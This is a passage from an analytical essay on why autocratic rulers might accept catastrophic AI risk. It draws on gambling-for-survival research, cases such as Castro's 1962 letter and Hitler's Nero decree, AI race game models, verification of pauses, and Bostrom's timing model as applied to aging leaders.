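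The prospect of execution also makes a ruler less willing to pay for safety. In the earlier example, a ruler with $100 billion at stake spent $2.3 billion on preventing a catastrophe. If he has a 90 percent chance of being overthrown and killed whatever he does, a catastrophe can take away only the remaining 10 percent chance of a life in office. His stake shrinks to $10 billion, which is too little for him to spend anything on prevention. He might be freer with money he expected to lose anyway, but he would need it more urgently to pay his guards.

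All of this assumes that the ruler thinks dying in a catastrophe is no worse than dying in a coup. A ruler who cared about his children, his country or his place in history would rather die in a coup than in a catastrophe that destroyed them too, so he would accept less risk of catastrophe than the table suggests.

### Gambling for survival

Gambling for survival means taking a potentially ruinous risk because the safe course would probably end in losing office. Political scientists usually call this gambling for resurrection, after Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), which is about leaders who know more about a foreign war than the public does. A leader who expects to lose office over a failing war has a reason to keep fighting, because a worse defeat would not increase that loss.

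*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) presents a recent version of the argument based on selectorate theory. It assumes that supporters keep a leader if his overall performance is good enough, and that a dispute with another country makes both very good and very bad results more likely. Suppose a dispute doubles the spread of possible results without changing the average. It would lower a leader's chance of keeping office from 93 percent to 77 percent, so he should avoid it. But if his chance were only 7 percent, a dispute would raise it to 23 percent, so he should start one.

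Valenzuela Correa and Smith conclude that democratic leaders, who are never very secure, will avoid disputes unless they are already likely to lose office. They expect new autocrats to be cautious too. Once an autocrat has replaced the supporters he distrusts, the rest are confident of keeping their rewards. He can then start a dispute for his own reasons and expect to stay in power even if it goes badly, as Saddam Hussein did after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991.

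Their data cover 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New autocrats and new democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates, but autocrats started more as their time in office went on, while democratic leaders started fewer. This pattern fits their account of why security makes autocrats bolder. It doesn't test the gamble, because nobody has monthly figures on how likely leaders thought they were to lose office. Democratic leaders are especially vulnerable at elections, but being close to one had no reliable effect on disputes. The theory doesn't clearly predict an effect, since an election should make losing leaders bolder and winning leaders more careful.

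A secure autocrat's boldness in foreign disputes is a poor guide to how he would handle AI, because loyal supporters could not save him from an AI catastrophe. A leader about to lose office is more worrying. In this model, losing office has the same value for him whether he retires safely or is executed. But an AI catastrophe would be much worse for him than safe retirement, so whether he would gamble with AI depends on whether he expects retirement or execution.

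Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, and asks whether leaders who lose a war stay in power, lose power, or lose power and are also exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one. They gain little by settling for a moderate defeat, so they keep fighting. Wars that mixed regimes are losing last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

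In *War and Punishment*, Goemans describes mixed regimes as governments in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. He expects a full dictator to leave a losing war fairly quickly, so that his enemies at home do not overthrow him. By the same reasoning, a dictator who could accept a modest failure and survive would have less reason to take a large risk with AI than a ruler whose rivals would jail him for any failure.

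Responsibility for the original decision may have a similar effect. Prorok studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders who were to blame for a war were more likely to be punished if it went badly, and less likely to end it or make concessions. A ruler who had staked his reputation on putting AI in charge of the army might find it just as hard to admit that the AI was dangerous and remove it.

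### Germany's submarine gamble

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) examines one such decision. By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders were pessimistic about winning the First World War. General Ludendorff, who helped direct the war, later admitted that defeat had seemed inevitable if the fighting went on. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse.

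Germany's leaders had promised their people land and money from the war because they were unwilling to offer political reform. They feared that a peace without these gains would bring down the monarchy and lead to a revolution that threatened their lives. On January 9, 1917, they decided to allow unrestricted submarine attacks on ships. They knew this would probably bring the United States into the war against them, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the gamble.

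British leaders had another way of staying in power because they were willing to share some of it, and a 1918 law more than doubled the number of people who could vote. They also expected to win, so they had little reason to gamble themselves. But they preferred to let Germany gamble rather than offer terms its leaders could accept.

The United States declared war in April 1917, and Germany lost the following year. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, fled to the Netherlands and lived there until 1941. This was a much better outcome for him than the revolution his government had feared, but he could not have counted on it in January 1917.

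Submarine warfare endangered the German regime but put its leaders at little risk of immediate death. Castro and Hitler left documents written when they believed they might soon die.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. In the early hours of October 27, Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, went to see the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and stayed until seven, dictating dozens of versions of a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* (Alekseev, 1962) reports that Castro saw only a 5 percent chance that the Americans would not attack.

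In the final text, *Fidel Castro's Letter*, dated October 26, Castro said an air attack was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he said, the Soviet Union must never let them use nuclear weapons first, and the invasion would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever". When Alekseev asked whether he meant a Soviet first strike, Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should act before them and "erase them from the face of the earth".

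Khrushchev answered on October 30, after he had agreed to withdraw the missiles. In the letters collected as *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 2015), he called the proposal wrong because it would have started a world war in which Cuba "would have burned". He wrote that communists fought imperialism to win, "not in order to die", and that the war's survivors would have blamed their leaders for failing to prevent it.

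Castro told the Soviet ambassador that Khrushchev had misunderstood him and that he had meant a strike only if Cuba were attacked, when Soviet people would be dying alongside Cubans (Alekseev, 1962, *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*). Castro later published his letter, and *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (Deseret News, 1990) took it as proof that he had not wanted an immediate attack. Limiting the strike to a response makes his proposal less reckless, but it does not show that he feared the result. In a further letter, he told Khrushchev he had known that nuclear war would annihilate Cuba, yet he had not asked him to withdraw the missiles (dwkcommentaries, *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*).

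An American occupation would have ended Castro's rule and probably his freedom or his life. In the formula, d₀ would have been close to 1 and O close to 0, so he personally would have had little more to lose in a nuclear war. But a Soviet strike would not have saved him, so he was not gambling for survival. In his letter he wrote about self-defence and the crimes of imperialism, which may well have been his real reasons. The letter is evidence that the prospect of his own death did not hold him back once he imagined that Cuba had been invaded.

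Castro's letter is weaker evidence of what he would have done if he had controlled the missiles, because writing a letter is much easier than ordering a launch. Castro also had trouble putting the proposal into words, and Alekseev reported that for a long time he could not understand Castro's intricate phrases.

### Hitler's demolition order

By March 1945, Germany had clearly lost the Second World War. According to the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, reported that the German economy could last only another four to eight weeks. He urged Adolf Hitler to help the population survive. On March 19, Hitler instead ordered officials and the army to destroy any transport, communications, factories and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use.

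*Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)* (Hitler and Speer, 1945) contains both the order and Speer's response. In the order, Hitler gave the military reason of weakening the enemy's advance and still wrote of recapturing lost territory. But in his letter of March 29, Speer wrote that Hitler had told him on the evening before the order that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. Hitler had said there was no need to preserve even what people would require for a primitive existence, because the best of them were already dead.

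Speer later used the letter in his defence at the Nuremberg trials, so he had an interest in how it made him look. Yet he had addressed it to Hitler, who knew what he himself had said that evening. The historian Ulrich Schlie takes a similar view of the order, arguing that Hitler ruthlessly equated his own fate with that of the German people. CASSIS summarises his article in *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's “Nero Order” of 19 March 1945* (2025).

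Hitler killed himself six weeks after giving the order. Wrecking Germany's railways and food supplies might have delayed defeat a little, but it could not have saved him. The simple model predicts that a doomed ruler will stop paying to protect other people. Hitler went further and tried to destroy what Germans would need after his death. He cared about something beyond his own life, but this did not make him more careful, because he did not think the German people deserved to outlive his rule.

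Speer had more reason than Hitler to care about the bridges and factories, since he could hope to live in Germany after the war. He put his own ministry in charge of carrying out any demolition, which allowed him to obstruct it. He served 20 years in prison and died in 1981. If Hitler could have sent the demolition order to machines that obeyed only him, it would not have mattered that Speer expected to outlive him.

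### Rulers who gave way

Castro and Hitler are famous partly because they were so extreme. Many rulers in serious trouble have backed down or fled.

Khrushchev faced the same crisis as Castro but had a way out, while Castro thought he himself had none. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962), Khrushchev presented the retreat as a success because the United States had promised not to invade Cuba, and he could tell his colleagues the same thing. They removed him two years later, partly for his handling of Cuba, and he lived on a state pension until his death in 1971. He had helped make this outcome possible in 1957, when he defeated his rivals in the party leadership and sent them to minor posts instead of having them shot, as Stalin would have done. One of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, became ambassador to Mongolia.

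Other rulers have left their countries. Bashar al-Asad, who succeeded his father Hafez as ruler of Syria, flew to Russia in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. Saddam Hussein rejected an American ultimatum to leave Iraq in March 2003, and the new Iraqi government hanged him in 2006. These examples do not prove that having a refuge makes rulers careful, because Asad's army had collapsed and he may have had no risky way left to try to keep power.

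The formula shows why a refuge might matter. For a ruler who could cut his chance of overthrow from 30 to 10 percent, the promise of a comfortable retirement lowers the risk of catastrophe he would accept from 22 percent to 2 percent. A refuge also gives a ruler more to lose in a catastrophe. The ruler with a 90 percent chance of overthrow had only $10 billion at stake when he expected execution. If life after office is worth 0.9 as much as holding office, his stake rises to $91 billion. He then spends about $2.2 billion on prevention, and everyone's risk falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent.

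A safe exit would do much less for a secure ruler. If he has a 5 percent chance of being overthrown, it raises his stake only from $95 billion to $99.5 billion, which hardly changes what he spends on prevention. The offer matters most when he is close to falling, but by then he may not trust anyone who makes it.

A ruler who is promised a safe exile would have some reason to doubt the promise. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 and went to Nigeria, where he had been offered asylum. In 2006 Nigeria gave him up for trial over his part in the war in neighbouring Sierra Leone, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. His victims had a strong claim to that trial, and the prospect of being tried may deter other rulers from similar crimes. But that prospect also makes exile less attractive to rulers who have already committed them. If a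 ruler thinks there is an even chance that his hosts will hand him over to people who would kill him, a retirement worth 0.9 is worth only 0.45 to him. To cut his chance of overthrow from 30 to 10 percent, he would then accept up to a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with the 2 percent risk he would accept if he trusted the promise completely.

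## Rival states and the ruler's fear of falling behind

A ruler who feels safe from his own people may still fear another country. If a rival state built far more powerful AI first, its leaders might be able to disarm his army and remove him from office. That fear can lead him to build dangerous AI even though both he and the rival's ruler want to live.

### Two rulers who both want to live

Suppose each of two rulers must either rush to build the most powerful AI he can or hold back. Each state that rushes adds an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A ruler who holds back while the other rushes also faces a 30 percent chance that the rival will use his AI to destroy him. If both rush, neither gets far enough ahead to do that. Each ruler values keeping his position at 1 and losing it, through death or defeat, at 0.

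| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler holds back | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Ruler rushes | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The 0.63 is 0.9 × 0.7, because the ruler has to survive the rival's AI and then the rival. The 0.81 is 0.9 × 0.9, because he has to survive two dangerous AI projects.

If the rival holds back, the ruler does best to hold back too, since rushing would only put his life at risk. If the rival rushes, the ruler does better to rush, because that adds a 10 percent chance of death but removes a 30 percent chance of destruction. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. When both rulers hold back, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true when both rush. Both would prefer to hold back together, but each will do so only if he trusts the other to do the same.

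Once the ruler is sure that his rival will rush, the danger from the rival's AI doesn't affect his choice, because he can't remove it. He weighs only the danger from his own AI against the danger of being left behind. Even if the rival's AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, rushing would be worth 0.45 to him and holding back 0.35, so he would still rush.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a similar choice, in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares only about its own survival, and thinks a decisive Chinese advantage is as bad as a loss of control, will take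 the 10 percent risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

So far, the only benefit of winning the race has been safety from the rival. If winning alone is instead worth w times the status quo, rushing while the other holds back is worth 0.9w, which is more than 1 once w passes about 1.11. Above that point, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both rulers end up with 0.81 when they could have had 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because a ruler who was certain that his rival would hold back would still rush.

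The game changes in the other direction if falling behind does less harm. Suppose the ruler would lose only a tenth of what he values, perhaps in trade and influence. If the rival rushes, holding back is then worth 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.873, to him, compared with 0.81 for rushing. He holds back whatever the rival does, and would do so as long as he stood to lose less than a third of what he values by falling behind.

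Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage would require AI that could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate and that arrived too suddenly for other states to catch up. A ruler with nuclear weapons may therefore have less to fear from coming second than the word "race" suggests. But he can lose more than his country does, because even a modest setback for the country could humiliate him abroad and encourage his generals to overthrow and kill him.

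### How race models count the developer's own death

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the one that caused it. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

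If nobody knows how skilled any team is, and safety is low enough to leave some danger, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1, two teams that dread losing as much as disaster (e = 1) run a 50 percent risk. If they mind losing half as much, the risk falls to zero. Five teams with e = 1 run an 80 percent risk. Information can make the race more dangerous: if the two teams with e = 1 learn their own skill, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. These teams know that a disaster would ruin them, and they cut corners anyway.

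Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that want to be first to build AI able to do most human mental work. A country that develops it carefully while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

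(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a game of trust if c is larger. For example, if accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and winning is worth $10 trillion more than coming second, fear makes a stable agreement possible only when the shared cost is above $2 trillion.

In this model, both countries suffer the full loss c as soon as one accelerates. The other loses nothing more by joining the race, so it always joins, however terrible the catastrophe would be. A ruler has more reason for caution in the two-ruler game, because each rush adds its own risk. If each rush had a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, a ruler would rather face the 30 percent danger from his rival than rush himself. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

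Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. The country that deploys a powerful AI first pays I to build it. With probability π the AI is safe and the country gains V; otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader is better off than the follower whenever πV > I. D has dropped out, because the follower dies in the catastrophe too.

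Suppose the AI costs $1 trillion to build and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country $100 trillion. A country would deploy first if the prize were worth more than $1.1 trillion, even though deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above $12.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Raising the cost of catastrophe to $1,000 trillion raises the upper figure to $112 trillion but doesn't change the lower one. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't strike first can avoid the war, so it has more reason to wait if the war would be more destructive.

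This result depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if the ruler waits. Tan describes a race already under way, in which a country can only lead or follow. If both countries could stop, D would matter again. The same is true in the two-ruler game, where rushing alone gives 0.9, which is better than 0.63 but worse than 1.0.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if a ruler trusts his own engineers more than his rival's. In Tan's model, such a ruler has an extra incentive to lead, equal to D times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. If he thinks his AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and his rival's has an 80 percent chance, the incentive is worth $10 trillion when D is $100 trillion. He would deploy his AI to stop his rival's even if it were otherwise worth nothing to him.

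Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful, because their model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each state values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −C. If the states are evenly matched, are fairly sure the technology is possible, and value losing at 0, the formulas imply that each would keep to a mutual pause if C were above about 1.6. Each would pause even against a racing rival if C were above about 8.9. Between those figures, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

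A state that is behind would keep to a mutual pause only at a higher value of C. If the leading state would win 88 percent of races run at equal speed, it would keep to the pause even if C were zero, but the trailing state would do so only if C were above about 3.6.

All four models count the catastrophe as a loss to whoever causes it, but the players are teams or countries. A country can treat extinction as far worse than defeat. A ruler who expects the victorious rival to kill him would die either way, so if he cares only about himself, the two are equally bad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, his C is zero, and he would break a mutual pause if the sides were evenly matched. One side eventually wins in that model even if both pause, so restraint leaves him with an even chance of losing everything. In the two-ruler game, by contrast, mutual restraint keeps both rulers in office. A selfish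 ruler's willingness to stop may therefore depend on whether he expects the pause to last.

### Rulers with a stake but no leverage

Most rulers are not in this race. Roussel and colleagues limit their model to two states because so few have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman have the United States and China in mind. The ruler of a country with no frontier AI could die in the catastrophe but can do little to prevent it, like Tan's follower, who suffers the disaster whatever he does.

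Suppose a ruler has $100 billion at stake and faces a 10 percent risk of losing it to other countries' AI. If the most he can do is lower that risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, doing so is worth only $10 million to him. A second ruler with the same stake and the same level of risk, who could remove all of it by closing his own laboratories, would value doing so at $10 billion. The first ruler may therefore do almost nothing, even if he is just as frightened as the second.

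He may spend the money on protecting himself instead. A shelter that saved 90 percent of his stake would be worth up to $9 billion to him. The ruler in the earlier example, who could buy safety for everyone at a reasonable price, would pay no more than $2.3 billion for the same shelter.

Some rulers without frontier AI have other leverage. A country that makes advanced chips could refuse to sell them. A nuclear power such as Russia could threaten to attack data centres. Katzke and Futerman think a state might do so if it saw a rival's project as a threat to its existence. Smaller states could act together, but each would be tempted to leave the effort to the others, like the ten rulers in the earlier example.

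The argument from self-preservation therefore applies most directly to the few leaders who can order a frontier project to stop, which most dictators cannot do.

### Why a shared fear could help

In the two-ruler game, fear makes an agreement easier for those few leaders to reach. The table shows how confident a ruler must be that his rival will hold back before he holds back himself, with the danger of being destroyed after falling behind held at 30 percent.

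| Chance that each rush kills everyone | Confidence he needs in his rival |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 29% |
| More than 30% | None |

As rulers' estimate of the danger rises from 10 to 20 percent, the range Hinton gives, the confidence they need in each other falls by more than half. Rulers who think the danger is around 1 percent would have to trust each other almost completely.

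In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar effect in a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would give both the highest economic growth. Adding the existential risks that build up as AI develops can create conditions for cooperation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a threat grave enough to make enemies cooperate fairly quickly.

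Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the good counterargument that governments taking AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake. In the two-ruler game, a briefing might convince a ruler that the risk is 20 percent instead of 10, which would raise the prize needed to tempt him from 1.11 to 1.25 times the status quo. But if the same briefing also convinced him that winning was worth 1.3 times the status quo, he would still want to rush alone.

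*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that quotes Aschenbrenner, answers that, at any given risk, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how winning compares with dying, not on how bad it would be to lose. But the worse losing would be, the more the rulers need to trust each other. If a ruler who fell behind had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, he would need 88 percent confidence in his rival instead of 64 percent.

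### Checking that the other side has stopped

Neither ruler can be confident that the other will hold back just because he also fears a catastrophe, since a frightened ruler who expects his rival to rush will rush too. Baker and colleagues warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others are doing the same.

The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a ruler thinks there is an even chance that his rival is secretly rushing, and he needs 64 percent confidence to hold back. Inspectors who would catch a secret rush 60 percent of the time look and find nothing. His confidence rises to 71 percent, and he holds back. Katzke and Futerman also think imperfect verification could be enough, because both sides gain so much from restraint. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 if both hold back, 2 for rushing alone, 1 if both rush and 0 for holding back alone.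 With those numbers, a state needs only 11 percent confidence in its rival. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their argument.)

Inspectors have a harder job in a prisoner's dilemma, since they must also make cheating worse than restraint for the cheat. If winning alone is worth 1.3 times the status quo, a secret rush yields 1.17 when nobody notices and 0.81 when the rival finds out early enough to rush as well. Honest restraint yields 1.0, so inspectors would have to catch at least 47 percent of cheats in time.

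Baker and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips are doing. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure how much power they use. Governments could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use spies. The technical methods need a lot more research before they would work against a determined state. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. That is a particular problem with dictatorships, where an engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners might risk his life.

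The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work, but think a ban on superintelligence could avoid much of the problem, since the largest data centres are hard to hide and states could keep their military AI elsewhere. They concede that this would be harder if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

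Even good inspections may work only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The leader has less time to respond, so both sides need more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs one of them more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the start. The agreement also lasts longer, 25.5 months, if both countries commit to matching safety research that the other can check. These figures depend on assumed values,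 but they are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed.

Tan expects the greatest danger near the end of a race, when inspectors might report that one country is almost ready to deploy. The other could then rush out an unsafe system because it was about to lose everything. Tan proposes promising the loser a share of the winnings to make falling behind less frightening. In the example with a $100 trillion catastrophe, the share would have to be about 48 percent. The promise has the same weakness as an offer of safe exile, because the ruler has to trust someone who may soon be powerful enough to break it.

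## Old age, time in office and the hope of a longer life

Even a promise that a ruler trusts matters little to him if he expects to die before anyone has to keep it. A threat also matters little if he expects to die first. The calculations so far assumed the catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but a 75-year-old ruler who hears that AI might kill everyone in 20 years may think of it as somebody else's problem.

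### How far ahead a ruler looks

How much a distant catastrophe matters to a ruler depends on how long he expects to hold office and to live. It also depends on how much he cares about what happens after his death, for example to his children, his party or his reputation.

If a catastrophe is 20 years away, a ruler who has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of still being in power when it happens. If he has a 5 percent chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for an American man in his late seventies, he has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of still being alive. He therefore has reason to worry about extinction further into the future than he worries about threats to his office alone.

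The table uses these chances in the earlier model of safety spending, with $100 billion at stake, a starting risk of 10 percent and k = $1 billion. The ruler has to pay for safety today.

| What he would lose | Chance he still has it to lose | Stake as he sees it today | Spending on safety | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life or office, now | 100% | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% |
| Life, in 20 years | 36% | $36 billion | $1.3 billion | 2.8% |
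| Office, in 20 years | 12% | $12 billion | $0.2 billion | 8.2% |

The middle row is probably too optimistic. A real ruler's risk of dying rises as he ages, and in his nineties he would have fewer years left to lose. He may also care less about the distant future. If he discounts the future by 3 percent a year, his stake falls from $36 billion to about $20 billion, and he leaves a risk of 5 percent.

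Long-serving dictators, though, tend to hold office for about as long as they live. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, examined 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power between 1992 and 2019. Those who were at least 65 and had already ruled for 20 years ruled for a median of 30 years in total. Half of those who had also concentrated power in their own hands died in office. Coups removed only 10 percent of all leaders who had lasted 20 years. Such a ruler has almost as much reason to fear losing power in the distant future as dying then, but he still has little selfish reason to fear either if it would come after he expects to be dead.

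### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Old age can also make a ruler want dangerous AI sooner, because the AI might keep him alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, it might produce medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. With a probability of failure x, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

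(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The answer depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers made the system safer, but the old and the young would disagree about whether to do so. Suppose that superintelligence would be perfectly safe in five years, and that a ruler cares only about living to see it succeed. With a 5 percent yearly risk of death, he has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of dying during the wait, so he would accept up to a 23 percent risk of catastrophe to have superintelligence now. Someone with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, which is typical of people in their thirties, would accept only about 1 percent.

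A ruler who wanted to enjoy his longer life in office would be in even more of a hurry. If he had a 10 percent chance of losing power each year, he would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 41 percent. But an old ruler is much less likely to die during a short pause than a long one. The ruler with a 5 percent yearly risk of death has only a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a six-month pause, so he would agree to it if it cut a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to below 18 percent.

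In Bostrom's fuller model, the risk of catastrophe falls gradually, and it is best to launch once it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table assumes that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The waiting times for the average person are Bostrom's, and the others come from putting different death rates into his formula.

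| Yearly chance of dying | Risk at which he would launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 27 years | 35 years |
| 2.5% (average person) | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 4 years |

The first row exaggerates young people's patience, because the formula assumes that their risk of dying would stay at 0.2 percent as they aged. The difference between the other two rows is more believable. Bostrom concludes that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch. In many of the cases he studies, he finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, since researchers could learn most from testing the finished system.

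Impatience makes the gamble less attractive, because most of the extra years are far away. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 percent to 44 percent for the average person, and from 99 percent to 62 percent for the ruler with a 5 percent yearly risk of death. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

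### Why longer life might tempt a ruler more than money

A dictator who already has palaces and billions of dollars has little use for more money, but he cannot buy another century of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models how much extinction risk people would accept in return for greater wealth or longer lives. Under the same assumption about the falling value of extra consumption that gave the earlier estimate of the ruler's stake, they would accept at most a 4.9 percent risk for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. Even for infinite consumption, they would accept only 7.1 percent. But if the AI that brought 10 percent growth also halved death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they would accept 29 percent.

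Safety research could therefore also backfire sometimes. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than is rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, the ruler who would accept a 23 percent risk to avoid a five-year delay would wait if the risk were 30 percent. If a new technique cut the risk to 20 percent, he would launch immediately. Everyone would then face a 20 percent risk, whereas without the technique they would have had a safe system five years later.

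An old ruler would be more willing to delay superintelligence if medicine improved without it. If better treatment cut his yearly risk of death from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, he would have only a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a five-year delay. Bostrom makes the same point about treatments for ageing, and notes that even the prospect of them could justify a longer wait. The ruler's wish to live longer might therefore be fairly harmless if he spent his money on medical research, including less powerful AI built for that purpose.

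Critics object that most people want more than a long life for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says he cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss whether people would consent to the gamble. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader compares the paper's outlook to that of someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing other people. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the narrow view as a complete guide to what is right, but thinks its implications are worth working out.

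These are strong objections to basing public policy on the model. They matter less for predicting what a dictator would do, because the ruler in selectorate theory is indifferent to other people's deaths and does not need their consent. Real rulers may not be that selfish.

### What Putin and Xi said about living to 150

On September 3, 2025, a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and how long people might live as they walked to a military parade in Beijing, according to Reuters' *Hot Mic Picks Up Putin, Xi Discussing Organ Transplants, Immortality* (2025). Putin said through his interpreter that repeated transplants could make people younger and even immortal. Xi answered that people might live to 150 this century, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and Immortality* (2026). Both men were 72. Kim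 Jong Un, about 30 years younger, was walking with them.

The exchange lasted less than a minute, and *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* (Troianovski and Buckley) calls it small talk. Putin later said at a press conference that modern treatments, including transplants, gave people reason to hope. But neither man mentioned AI in the remarks that these outlets quote. The method they discussed, replacing one organ after another, is also unlikely to prevent ageing because ageing affects the whole body, as Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out.

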